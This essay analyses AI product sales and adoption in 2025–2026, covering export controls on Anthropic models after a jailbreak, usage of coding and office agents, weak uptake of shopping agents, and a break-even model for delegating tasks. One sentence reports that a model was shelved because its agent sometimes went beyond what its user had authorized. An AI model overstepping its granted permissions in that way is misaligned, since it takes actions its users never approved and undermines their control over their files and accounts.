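Fable 5 was on sale for four days. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The order was an export control, a legal limit on who may receive or use a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that it took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check every customer's nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping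 US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had therefore cut off everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the method narrow and said it would also work on rival models such as GPT-5.5. Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, prompted the order by talking to officials after Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's restrictions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models, so it stood to lose money from the ban.

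According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. The department had allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days earlier, Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms, including the API and Claude Code, on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). Customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider may have waited longer.

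Anthropic has not published its revenue from Fable 5 or either version of Mythos, but a hypothetical example shows how an interruption like the ban can distort a run rate. If Fable 5 earned $10 million on each day it was available, it earned $100 million in the 28 days from 10 June to 7 July, because it was on sale for only ten of them. Anthropic's formula multiplies that by 13, which gives a run rate of $1.3 billion. Without the ban, the same daily revenue would have given a run rate of $3.64 billion.

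Anthropic's total revenue would have fallen by less than its revenue from Fable 5, because Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed on sale, according to Mondaq. Many customers could have gone back to those models for three weeks. If a customer switched to Opus and never returned, that would suggest Fable 5 was not much better for that customer's work. Only Anthropic knows how many customers did this.

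OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. The government asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 2026 and withheld its cyber functions from ordinary customers, who could still use it for work such as coding and operating a computer. Astra's early sales understate what customers would have spent, because the September pause kept some from subscribing to the $200 plan. Others, such as security firms that test clients' systems for weaknesses, could not buy the functions they wanted.

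OpenAI shelved a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds in the autumn. The safety problem might also have hurt sales, since firms would hesitate to give an agent access to their files and accounts if it sometimes went beyond what its user had authorized. But the model never went on general sale, so its lack of sales is not evidence that buyers would have turned it down.

### Revenue while the best model was off the market

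Anyone could use Sora, and half of its users left, so its low revenue is evidence about demand, although cost and competition complicate that evidence. Most of Anthropic's customers could not buy Mythos, so low revenue from that model would not show how many of them wanted it or how much it could do.

Anthropic's sales grew steeply during the same months, from a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to an average of about $44 billion a year over the first nine months of 2026. Fable 5 contributed to sales from July to September, but it was on sale for only four days before July. Until then, almost all of Anthropic's customers were paying for weaker models, mainly the Opus and Sonnet lines. The company's revenue that spring was therefore a poor guide to what the best AI systems could do, because it came from models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

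The partners with access to Mythos may have spent heavily, since a few large customers can bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. News of a model too dangerous to release may also have helped sell Anthropic's other models. But the growth does not show that Mythos would have sold well at a price that covered its cost.

The restrictions may also have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue in October and November 2026, along with GPT-6.2's weak debut and the price cuts. OpenAI might otherwise have begun selling GPT-6.1 Astra in those months. If customers would have paid for it, part of the stall came from limited supply.

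## Agents that sold and agents that did not, late 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic sold its coding agent, Claude Code, throughout those months. A coding agent reads a software project's files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if something breaks. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code had reached an annual revenue run rate of $1 billion, about six months after its general release. By early 2026 the figure was above $2.5 billion. OpenAI had halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from all its agents to $1.4 billion.

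A $100 Claude Max subscription covers both Claude Code and the chatbot, so Anthropic has to choose how much of it to credit to Claude Code. Its prospectus gives no separate figure for Claude Code. But even if half of the $2.5 billion credited to Claude Code belonged to the chatbot, Claude Code would have been earning nearly as much as OpenAI had hoped to earn from all its agents.

OpenAI has published user counts instead of revenue for Codex, its coding agent. Codex was first released in April 2025 and had about 1 million weekly users in February 2026 and 5 million by the end of May. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, which puts the January figure below 1 million. Codex took about ten months to reach a quarter of the audience that ChatGPT agent had in its launch weeks, but its users stayed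 and more joined.

### Ten million weekly users

OpenAI's count of weekly agent users, which combines Codex and ChatGPT Work, passed 10 million on 21 July 2026. ChatGPT Work had launched on 9 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex alone had 6 million users on 12 July and roughly 8 million by the middle of the month. Codex had taken six weeks to grow from 5 million to 6 million, then gained another 2 million within days.

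Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after the company released its GPT-5.6 model. At about the same time, ChatGPT Work went on sale and Sam Altman repeatedly reset subscribers' usage limits, so the count doesn't show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from free extra use.

The 10 million figure is also a company estimate. The Next Web points out that it is not a count of paying customers or business seats, and does not show how often people come back. OpenAI did not define the figure closely, so it is unclear whether someone who uses both products counts once or twice, or how little use in a week counts as active. OpenAI had opened Codex to free accounts and to the cheap Go plan when it launched a Mac app, so some of the 10 million paid little or nothing.

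Codex and ChatGPT Work had 35 million weekly users by the time OpenAI introduced its $500 plan, according to Constantin. So the ten million users counted less than two weeks after a launch were not just a burst of curiosity, like the 4 million who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025. But 35 million is only about 3% of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users in the third quarter, and OpenAI's goal for ChatGPT agent had been 10%. By that standard, Codex and ChatGPT Work have fallen short too.

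### Heavy use by a small group

Johnston and colleagues had access to OpenAI's usage data, which no outsider has. All six authors work for OpenAI or had paid contracts with it, so their choice of what to measure deserves some suspicion, but several of the results are unflattering. They compared people on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff over the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

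| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of all tokens the two products wrote | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once (one week) | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

On personal plans, Codex users made up fewer than 1% of users but accounted for 16.5% of the tokens, so the average Codex user generated at least 16 times as many as the average user overall. Agents write a lot of text, and much of it is of no interest to anyone, so token counts overstate the value people got. The counts do show where the computing went and, for customers who pay by use, where the money went.

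The same concentration appears within individual professions. Among engineers at outside organizations, Codex wrote 88.3% of all tokens, but its share for the average engineer was 26.8%. A minority of engineers had given it most of their work, and many others had not started using it. Among legal staff, the corresponding shares were 17.6% and 1.9%.

People also began to request longer tasks. In December 2025, 35.4% of active Codex users on personal plans sent at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more, and by May 2026 the share was 70.2%. The share who sent at least one eight-hour request rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Johnston and colleagues used an AI model to estimate these times from the requests of a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates measure what people asked for, and Codex may have done much of it badly. But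 users who were disappointed with its work on one-hour tasks would have had little reason to request eight-hour ones.

Business users were at least 17 times as likely as personal users to have tried Codex, although both groups could use the same models. Johnston and colleagues conclude that uptake depends on context as well as capability: whether the agent can reach the right files, what managers expect, what staff know how to do, and whether someone reviews the results. That is reasonable, but the two groups also want different things. Software companies buy business plans partly to get Codex, while the personal plans include hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for homework or recipes and have no code to write. Some of the gap would remain even if personal users had the same file access and support as business users.

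### What ChatGPT Work kept and what it changed

ChatGPT Work comes close to what OpenAI had promised for ChatGPT agent a year earlier. The user describes a whole task, and the system divides it into steps and may work for hours before returning a spreadsheet, a slide deck, a document or a small web app. It can also operate a computer through the screen, as Operator did.

The tasks are different, however. OpenAI had shown Operator doing errands and ChatGPT agent doing a mix of errands and office work. For ChatGPT Work it named business customers such as Virgin Atlantic and Nvidia, and The Next Web reports that finance teams used the tools for the monthly closing of accounts. This is tedious work that involves pulling figures from several systems, reconciling them and building a presentation.

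ChatGPT Work also connects to services such as Slack and Google Drive, so it can read the documents a task depends on, whereas Operator worked only through its browser. It uses screen control for software it can't reach any other way. Employers can cap spending, choose which tools the agent may use and review what it did. A cautious company would want those controls before giving any agent access to its files.

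The model is also far stronger, since ChatGPT Work launched on GPT-5.6. Even GPT-5.6 Sol completed only about 27% of the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, although it passed about 63% of the checkpoints. That completion rate would be far too low for booking flights, but a monthly report that is about 60% right can be a useful draft because an accountant can correct the rest.

ChatGPT Work also has a clearer place in the product. Operator had its own website, and ChatGPT agent was a mode whose name did not make its purpose clear. With the new name, people at least know when to open it. OpenAI charges for it by use, as it does for Codex, so a firm that runs it all day pays more than one that tries it once.

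OpenAI changed all of this within a year, so the success of ChatGPT Work doesn't show which change mattered. A better model would have improved ChatGPT agent, and access to company files might have made even the old model worth using for some tasks.

### Four rides in the week of Halloween

Ordering a car or a meal has been a standard demonstration of AI agents at least since OpenAI launched Operator with Uber and DoorDash among its partners. In September 2026 such agents reached a large public. On 8 September Meta released Muse, a personal agent that uses a browser, fills in forms and connects to email and calendars. Within a week it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to Xataka's *De unos 320 millones de viajes y pedidos de Uber*, and Meta soon claimed more than 10 million users. Investors valued Instinct, a start-up with a similar agent, at $10 billion.

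On Uber's earnings call in early November, chief financial officer Balaji Krishnamurthy said that agents had booked four rides and about 500 Uber Eats orders in the week of Halloween, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026) and several other outlets. Uber handled about 320 million rides and orders that week. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* describes the 320 million as car rides, but Uber's quarterly total of 4.06 billion trips comes to about 312 million a week, and Expansión makes clear that this total includes deliveries.

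Agents therefore accounted for about 1.6 of every million transactions. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, since Uber's total is worldwide and they were not available everywhere. Muse's 10 million users were all in the United States and Canada, and no one has publicly confirmed that the main assistants can complete an Uber booking in Mexico. But if only a tenth of Uber's transactions came from places where agents could book, the agents' share there would still be 16 in a million.

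DoorDash had reported much the same on 29 October. Outside agents such as Muse and Instinct had brought it a few hundred orders in total since they began, while the company averaged three million orders a day in 2025, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026). TechRadar reports that Airbnb also said almost nobody used agents to reach it.

These counts include only orders that the companies recognize as coming from someone else's agent. DoorDash's few hundred exclude orders placed through its own AI tools. The companies might also mistake an agent for a person if it clicks through a website in its user's browser, as Operator's successors can. But even if Uber had missed 99 agent orders for each one it caught, the total would have been only about 50,000, or one in 6,000.

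According to TecnoAndroid's *Uber, gli agenti IA hanno prenotato solo 4 corse ad Halloween*, Mark Zuckerberg said that about 25% of people who had set up Muse used it every day. If every agent order at Uber that week had come from Muse, that would be one for every 20,000 Muse users. Some users do trust Muse with money, since more than a quarter of those who shop with it spend over about €175 on average, but they seldom use it to call a car. Low bookings at Uber are therefore poor evidence about other uses of personal agents.

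### The reasons companies give

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, pointed to how little time an agent can save. According to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026), people need 50 seconds on average to book a ride in the app and 90 seconds to reorder a favorite meal. If telling an agent where to go takes 20 seconds and approving the booking takes 10, the passenger saves 20 seconds. If one booking in 30 then goes wrong and takes ten minutes to sort out, the average saving falls to zero.

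Khosrowshahi chose the examples that suit an agent least. Reordering a favorite is the quickest kind of food order, and a week's groceries take much longer. DoorDash's selection had grown too large to browse, so it built an assistant that fills a grocery cart in under two minutes. At Uber, agents placed over a hundred times as many food orders as rides. Both numbers are tiny, but people may be more willing to let an agent choose a dish than book a ride they could book themselves in a minute.

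In August, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, gave another reason for the low traffic from agents: most AI companies had put business customers and coding tools ahead of anything that involves physical delivery, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). Someone still has to check what a store has in stock and find the right door in a tower block. If he is right, orders should grow once developers turn to shopping. They did so in September with Muse. Orders had not grown by late October, but seven weeks is a short time for people to change how they order food.

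Airbnb's Brian Chesky argued almost the reverse of Uber's case, that planning a trip takes a long time but people like doing it. In Perez, *Airbnb says it’s launching an AI travel agent in the first half*, he claims that 80% of travelers enjoy the research, and that they want to look at photographs, compare homes and decide together. He thinks agents like Muse suit simple routine tasks such as restaurant reservations. Uber's evidence suggests that few people were using agents for routine tasks either.

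All three companies have an interest in these explanations, because they want customers to open their apps, where they control what people see. Guests now book 66% of Airbnb nights in the app, according to Benzinga's *Airbnb Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Airbnb plans to release its own travel agent in the first half of 2027, and in November it sold some intellectual property to an AI laboratory that Chesky founded. DoorDash has begun testing an agent that takes orders by text message, which Entrepreneur's *DoorDash Wants You to Ditch Its App* (2026) describes as a competitor to Muse and Instinct. A low count also reassures shareholders who worry that somebody else's agent will come between Uber and its passengers.

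Some platforms keep agents out. Amazon blocked Muse, citing security, while Walmart admits agents in the hope of taking business from competitors. Xataka adds that shops have a commercial motive for blocking agents, because agents do not look at advertisements or buy on impulse. Blocking probably reduces agent purchases across online retail, but it is a weak explanation for Uber and DoorDash, which say they are willing to work with the developers. Khosrowshahi expects agents to bring Uber more demand.

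### Buying inside ChatGPT

OpenAI had tried to avoid handing shoppers over to another company's app. Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, let ChatGPT users in the United States buy products without leaving the conversation, at first from Etsy sellers. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled this back, letting merchants take payment through their own checkouts and focusing on helping people find products.

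That retreat also affects what merchants can count. When somebody asks ChatGPT for a good tent and then buys it on the shop's website, the shop records an ordinary human order. Chatbots may therefore be influencing many more purchases than merchants count as agent orders. This hardly matters for Uber, because few people need advice on which ride to take.

### How the two groups differ

The clearest difference between the agents that sold and those that did not is how much time they saved on each task. Suppose a programmer would need eight hours for each of two software jobs. If an agent gets one right and one wrong, and she spends half an hour checking each, she works nine hours instead of 16, including the eight she spends redoing the failed job. An agent that fails half the time is therefore still well worth having for that work, but one that fails one time in 30 isn't worth using to book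 a ride, which takes 50 seconds by hand.

Software is also easier to check. A programmer can run the code and, if it is wrong, usually go back to the previous version. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI first designed Codex for a field in which results are useful and comparatively easy to verify. Someone whose agent orders the wrong dinner finds out only when the food arrives. Agents that spend money also have to stop and ask for permission, and TecnoAndroid lists these interruptions among the reasons people do not use them.

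A third difference is who controls the place where the agent works. A coding agent works on files that belong to its user or the user's employer, who can give it access in an afternoon. A shopping agent needs the cooperation of a company that may have its own agent to promote. Airbnb controls its own support desk and has good reason to let an agent work there. Its AI systems now resolve about 40% of customer-support issues without a human, up from a third in the previous quarter, and its support cost per booking fell by more than 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026).

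Firms pay for Codex and ChatGPT Work by use, out of budgets that already cover expensive staff, whereas nobody has an obvious reason to pay to save 20 seconds. Zuckerberg has said that Muse needs a lot of computing power and that Meta hopes to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. He expects it to become profitable later through subscriptions and a share of transactions, though four rides a week would contribute little.

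Model quality may well explain why ChatGPT agent faded in 2025 and ChatGPT Work grew in 2026. It is a much weaker explanation for why Codex grew while booking agents did not, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer agents for both personal errands and code.

Lawyers provide the closest comparison between organizations with the same product and profession. At outside organizations, the average legal user did 1.9% of their AI work on Codex, measured in tokens. At OpenAI, the share for legal and recruiting staff rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. OpenAI had set no limits on use and had run training sessions, and its lawyers could ask the people who built the tool for help. The company also had a strong interest in seeing them use it. Contract work evidently did not rule out using Codex, but unlimited use, training and pressure from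 management came together while the tool was improving, so their effects are hard to separate.

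## Limited capability, cost, reliability or slow integration

In January 2026 OpenAI explained gaps like the one between its own lawyers and those at other firms by saying that its models can do far more than most customers ask of them. In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, wrote that firms buy little AI because the models still lack abilities that workers have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, have argued since April 2025 that a technology like AI takes decades to change an economy, however good it gets.

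Patel's argument implies that a product such as ChatGPT agent failed because of its model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that it would have struggled even with a much better one.

### Three accounts of the same gap

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It treats inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products as separate processes that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides of the same title list obstacles from invention to adoption: researchers crowd into the same ideas, products work in demonstrations but aren't reliable enough to sell, people take time to learn, and organizations and laws have to change.

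Slow adoption of AI is usually compared to the electrification of factories. In *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI*, Sadun says factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity. Changing the power source was the easy part, but owners then had to move their machines. She expects most firms to see no immediate gain from AI, and large differences even within a firm, because some departments find it much harder to adjust than others.

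According to Narayanan, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but they use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raises labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that an hour worked with AI is about 25% more productive, so the overall gain is small mainly because people use AI for so few hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example from the period of these releases is the slow uptake of reasoning models. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered such models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply with GPT-5, when ChatGPT began to switch to reasoning automatically. The earlier figure may partly reflect limited access, since only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in mid-2025. If reasoning models came mostly with a subscription, 1% of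 all users could have been as many as a fifth of the people who had access.

They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them readers. Anthropic's steep revenue growth in 2026 is harder for them to explain, though they could answer that five customers accounted for a quarter of the revenue and that much of it came from a single use, writing software.

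Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects the comparison with older technologies and dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse that hides missing abilities. He borrows an argument from the writer Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, so a model with the same abilities would too. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. The firm would also avoid the risk of hiring a stranger, because after vetting one copy it could start as many more as it wanted.

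Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that people don't need a training program for each small part of a job, and that the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides matters. He also infers from developers' spending that they don't expect models to learn this way soon. They pay suppliers to build environments where models practice using web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such tools by themselves.

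His main evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he says the developers' revenue is four orders of magnitude lower. That overstates the gap about tenfold. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion that month and OpenAI's had already reached $12 billion, so their combined revenue was roughly three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion. In late 2026 their combined sales were above $100 billion a year, or about a three-hundredth of the wage bill. The correction does not weaken his argument much, since a model that could replace a typical office worker would presumably bring in far more than that.

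But the comparison with immigrants leaves out that a new employee can sign a contract and take the blame for a mistake, and that every firm already has procedures for managing people. Even a flawless agent would have to wait for a security review, and it could not shop at Amazon while Amazon blocked it. Patel exempts coding from his complaint, and coding agents did spread within months. This suggests adoption can be quick once a tool is good enough, but the early customers were software firms, which install new tools more readily than hospitals do.

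Patel and Narayanan agree on more than the word "cope" suggests. Narayanan also argues in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, examines the assumptions behind the Princeton essay and likewise asks whether anyone can develop human-level AI in isolation from the real world. Patel and Narayanan disagree about how easily firms would adopt a model that learned on the job. Patel thinks they would adopt it more easily than they hire people. Narayanan and Kapoor think rules, institutions and working habits would still slow its adoption, because those barriers lie outside the model. None of the releases from 2024 to 2026 could learn a job the way a new employee does, so their sales can't settle that question.

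OpenAI agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people use little of what AI can already do, but it thinks the problem is urgent and that training and access can fix it. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described advanced tools as still only lightly integrated into real work.

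OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens (those the model generates while it reasons) as the median subscriber, though both pay the same price. It also reports that among active users of paid Enterprise accounts, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time.

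A sevenfold difference between heavy and typical users doesn't establish an overhang, because someone who wants a recipe needs less reasoning than an engineer does. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. By the Enterprise figures, 86% of users had tried reasoning and 81% had tried data analysis, so ignorance of the tools can explain only part of the light use. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find that customers should use more AI. Osborne (2026) presented the report in *How countries can end the capability overhang* as head of OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for working with governments.

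The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI has no clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want in its current form. He writes that if people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week and can't think what to do with it on an ordinary day, it hasn't changed their lives. OpenAI concedes some of its critics' points in its plans for 2026. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo calls speed, reliability and safety "table stakes" and promises that no release will make them worse.

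The dispute with OpenAI is mainly about how well the models do ordinary work. The company cites GDPval, its own test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 did about 70% of those tasks as well as industry experts. Five months later, the best system completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which also requires an agent to find its material and notice changes along the way. Customers are passing up large savings if the 70% carries over to real offices, but most are right to hold back if they would get something closer to 20.6%.

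### What a user gains by handing over a task

A simple inequality shows how much the success rate matters to someone deciding whether to use an agent. Let T be the time she needs to do the task herself, s the time to instruct the agent and check its work, p the probability that it succeeds, and r the time to clean up after a failure. Handing over the task saves time if

s + (1 − p)(T + r) < T

The left side is her expected time with the agent. She always spends s, and if the agent fails, she also spends r cleaning up and T doing the task herself. The agent saves her p(T + r) − (s + r) on average, so she breaks even when p = (s + r)/(T + r).

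The median *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. The table uses that figure for T and sets s and r at ten minutes each, which are illustrative guesses. The last column adds the $15.70 cost per attempt that Simular reported for its agent, converted into about 19 minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour.

| Success rate | Minutes saved, free agent | Minutes saved, agent at $15.70 |
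|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | −28 |
| 20.6% | 2 | −17 |
| 40% | 22 | 4 |
| 60% | 44 | 25 |
| 80% | 65 | 46 |

At a 20.6% success rate, the best result in June 2026, the user saves about two minutes on a task that takes an hour and a half, and she loses time once the charge is converted into minutes of her time. At 80% she saves more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt in June, and at that price she could not save time overall at any success rate, because $72 pays for 86 minutes of her time and instructing the model and checking its work takes the other ten.

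An agent can save little time on a short task. Even a perfect agent saves only about 20 seconds on a 50-second Uber booking. Operator's errands fell between the ride and the office task. If a purchase takes 15 minutes by hand and s and r are five minutes each, Operator would save about four minutes on average at the 71% success rate it had on its sample prompts. If the user has to watch the whole task, as Operator's rules required on email sites, s is at least as long as the task and the user saves no time.

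If instructing an agent and checking its work takes ten minutes, and cleaning up after a failure takes another ten, the agent must succeed 36% of the time to break even on a 45-minute task. In June, two leading agents completed at most 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes. At a 24% success rate, they would break even only if instructing and checking together took no more than about six minutes and cleaning up took no more than another six. The same two agents completed none of the longest tasks, where the possible savings are largest.

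The average success rate also doesn't show whether a user can tell in advance which tasks an agent will complete. Suppose two agents each complete 20 of 100 office tasks. One always succeeds on the same 20, so once the user has learned which they are, she hands over only those and saves 1,720 minutes. The other has a 20% chance on every task, and handing over all 100 saves her 120 minutes. The predictable agent saves about 14 times as much time, though both have the same success rate. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research center at Harvard, a 2026 paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged. A reader who replied to Patel's essay made a related point, that people make predictable mistakes while learning something such as calculus, whereas nobody has a good model of when an AI system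 will go wrong.

The inequality assumes that the user notices every failure. If she overlooks one in ten and each of those takes eight hours to repair, she needs a 44% success rate to break even instead of 19%. The inequality also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is too pessimistic for a report or a spreadsheet. If half the work in a failed attempt is usable but she needs 30 minutes to find the errors, she saves about 20 minutes per task at a 20.6% success rate. That probably explains why firms paid for ChatGPT Work while it was still failing most long tasks.

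### What each cause should look like

The five explanations for weak uptake correspond to different parts of the inequality, and each implies a different way for use to recover.

| Cause | Its place in the inequality | What should bring users back |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The charge adds to s | A lower price for the same model |
| Reliability | p is below break-even, or varies unpredictably | Use jumps once success passes break-even |
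| Slow integration | s starts high and falls as users learn and connect their files | Time: use grows steadily with an unchanged model |
| Limited capability | p is near zero on the tasks users care about, or those tasks save little | Only a better model |
| Supply limits | None; the user can't get the release | The end of the restriction |

If reliability is the limit, use would jump sharply only if users had similar tasks. Break-even reliability is 19% for the 96-minute task and 36% for the 45-minute one, so as agents improve, they become worthwhile for different people at different times, and total use rises more smoothly. That smooth rise could be mistaken for slow integration.

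Capability and reliability are also hard to tell apart because a better model usually improves both. They are easier to separate when developers keep the same model and improve how the agent is organized around it. Ma and colleagues added a planner and an inspector to an agent and tripled the number of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that the same model completed, so part of that model's failure was a problem of reliability. Developers tend to release a new model with a new price, interface and allowance, so outsiders see only the total effect.

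### How much a lower price raises use

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A small price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1, lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, and leaves it unchanged at 1.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one API. Several companies host the same open model at prices that differ and change daily, so the economists could measure how customers responded when one host became cheaper. They found a price elasticity of demand just above 1, but call it preliminary because they can't fully rule out that hosts set prices in response to demand. Two of the four economists work for Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

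The true figure for a whole model may be lower, since a developer who changes models has to test everything again, while one who changes hosts keeps the same model. Lisk (2026), in a paper for New York University's business school, estimated it at about 0.78 from weekly OpenRouter data. Lisk also found that customers rarely switch between open and proprietary models. The estimates imply that when one model's price rises by 10%, use of a rival of the same kind rises by about 1.2%, and use of a model of the other kind rises by less than 0.1%.

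*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the estimate by Demirer and colleagues with one from more detailed OpenRouter records. The comparison covers only open models, and the public data contain list prices, which may differ from what customers paid. A cruder method that compares different models instead of tracking changes over time gives a far smaller response to price. Models priced 10% lower on OpenRouter had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This does not show the effect of a price cut, because cheaper models are often worse.

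None of this measures what would have happened if OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-4.5, because the makers of closed models almost never change prices. Demirer and colleagues found a change in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open ones. As a rough guess from the two elasticities, lowering GPT-4.5's input price 30-fold, from $75 to GPT-4o's $2.50, would have multiplied its use by about 14 at an elasticity of 0.78 and by about 42 at 1.1. Revenue would have halved at the lower elasticity and risen by 40% at the higher one. OpenAI would have needed many times the chips for about the same revenue, so a price cut made no sense when the company had said it was out of GPUs.

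Doubling the price, as one developer suggested, looks better on the same assumptions. Use would have fallen by 42% to 53%, and revenue would have changed by between −7% and +17%. OpenAI could have freed about half of the chips with little loss of revenue, but it chose to free all of them. Either the revenue was too small to be worth the staff time or the company wanted the remaining chips more. Both estimates come from ordinary price changes, which are far smaller than a doubling or a thirtyfold cut.

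These customers also did not choose mainly on price. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same test scores, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Over about two years, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Still, 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of test results, when the top model scored above 0.7. Programmers chose models close to the top, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

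The most expensive models had few buyers. o1-pro, at $150 per million input tokens, has the highest price in the data used by *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which put the median below 50 cents by early 2026. GPT-5 Pro cost OpenRouter's customers about $35 per million tokens, averaged across input and output, soon after its release in late 2025. They bought about 2,600 times as many tokens of Claude Sonnet 4, at about $2 per million, and spent about 145 times as much on it. GPT-5 Pro had less time on sale, which explains some of the difference but surely not most of it.

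### Testing the causes against the releases

ChatGPT agent and the Sora app are a clearer test of whether price limits use than any model in the API, because users paid nothing extra for each use within their plan's limits. Subscribers had already paid for the agent, and Sora's basic allowance was free. Three quarters of the agent's users stopped using it within months, and Sora lost half of its daily users. The price to users therefore can't explain either decline, although the cost to OpenAI mattered a great deal for Sora.

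Slow integration doesn't fit those two any better. If subscribers needed time to learn what the agent was good for, its use should have grown after launch, even with the same model and price. Slow integration fits Atlas much better, because people had to switch browsers to use it. It also fits the gap in Codex use between business and personal users of the same models, although many personal users had no code to write.

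Similarly, in surveys of American employees, the share who use AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Since 2024, most of the growth has come from occasional users who became frequent ones. This pattern fits gradual integration, but the models also improved in those years, which could explain some of the growth. Employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. But better-managed firms might both have clearer strategies and employ more people whose work suits AI, so the effect of the strategy itself may be smaller than that gap.

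Firms also tend to stay with the model they have, so a new model needs time to replace it. In any given month, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's withdrawal from the API less than seven weeks after it went on sale, which was too soon for integration to show in the numbers, however good the model was.

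The growth in use of OpenAI's agents in the second half of 2026 looks most like the jump that a reliability threshold would produce. Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work more than tripled between July and the end of September. Over roughly the same months, the best full score on *OSWorld 2.0* rose from 20.6% to between 28% and 44%. With the illustrative inputs, that raises the time saved on a 96-minute task from 2 minutes to between 10 and 27. But ChatGPT Work was new in July, OpenAI was giving away extra allowances, and many of the users were writing code, which *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't test.

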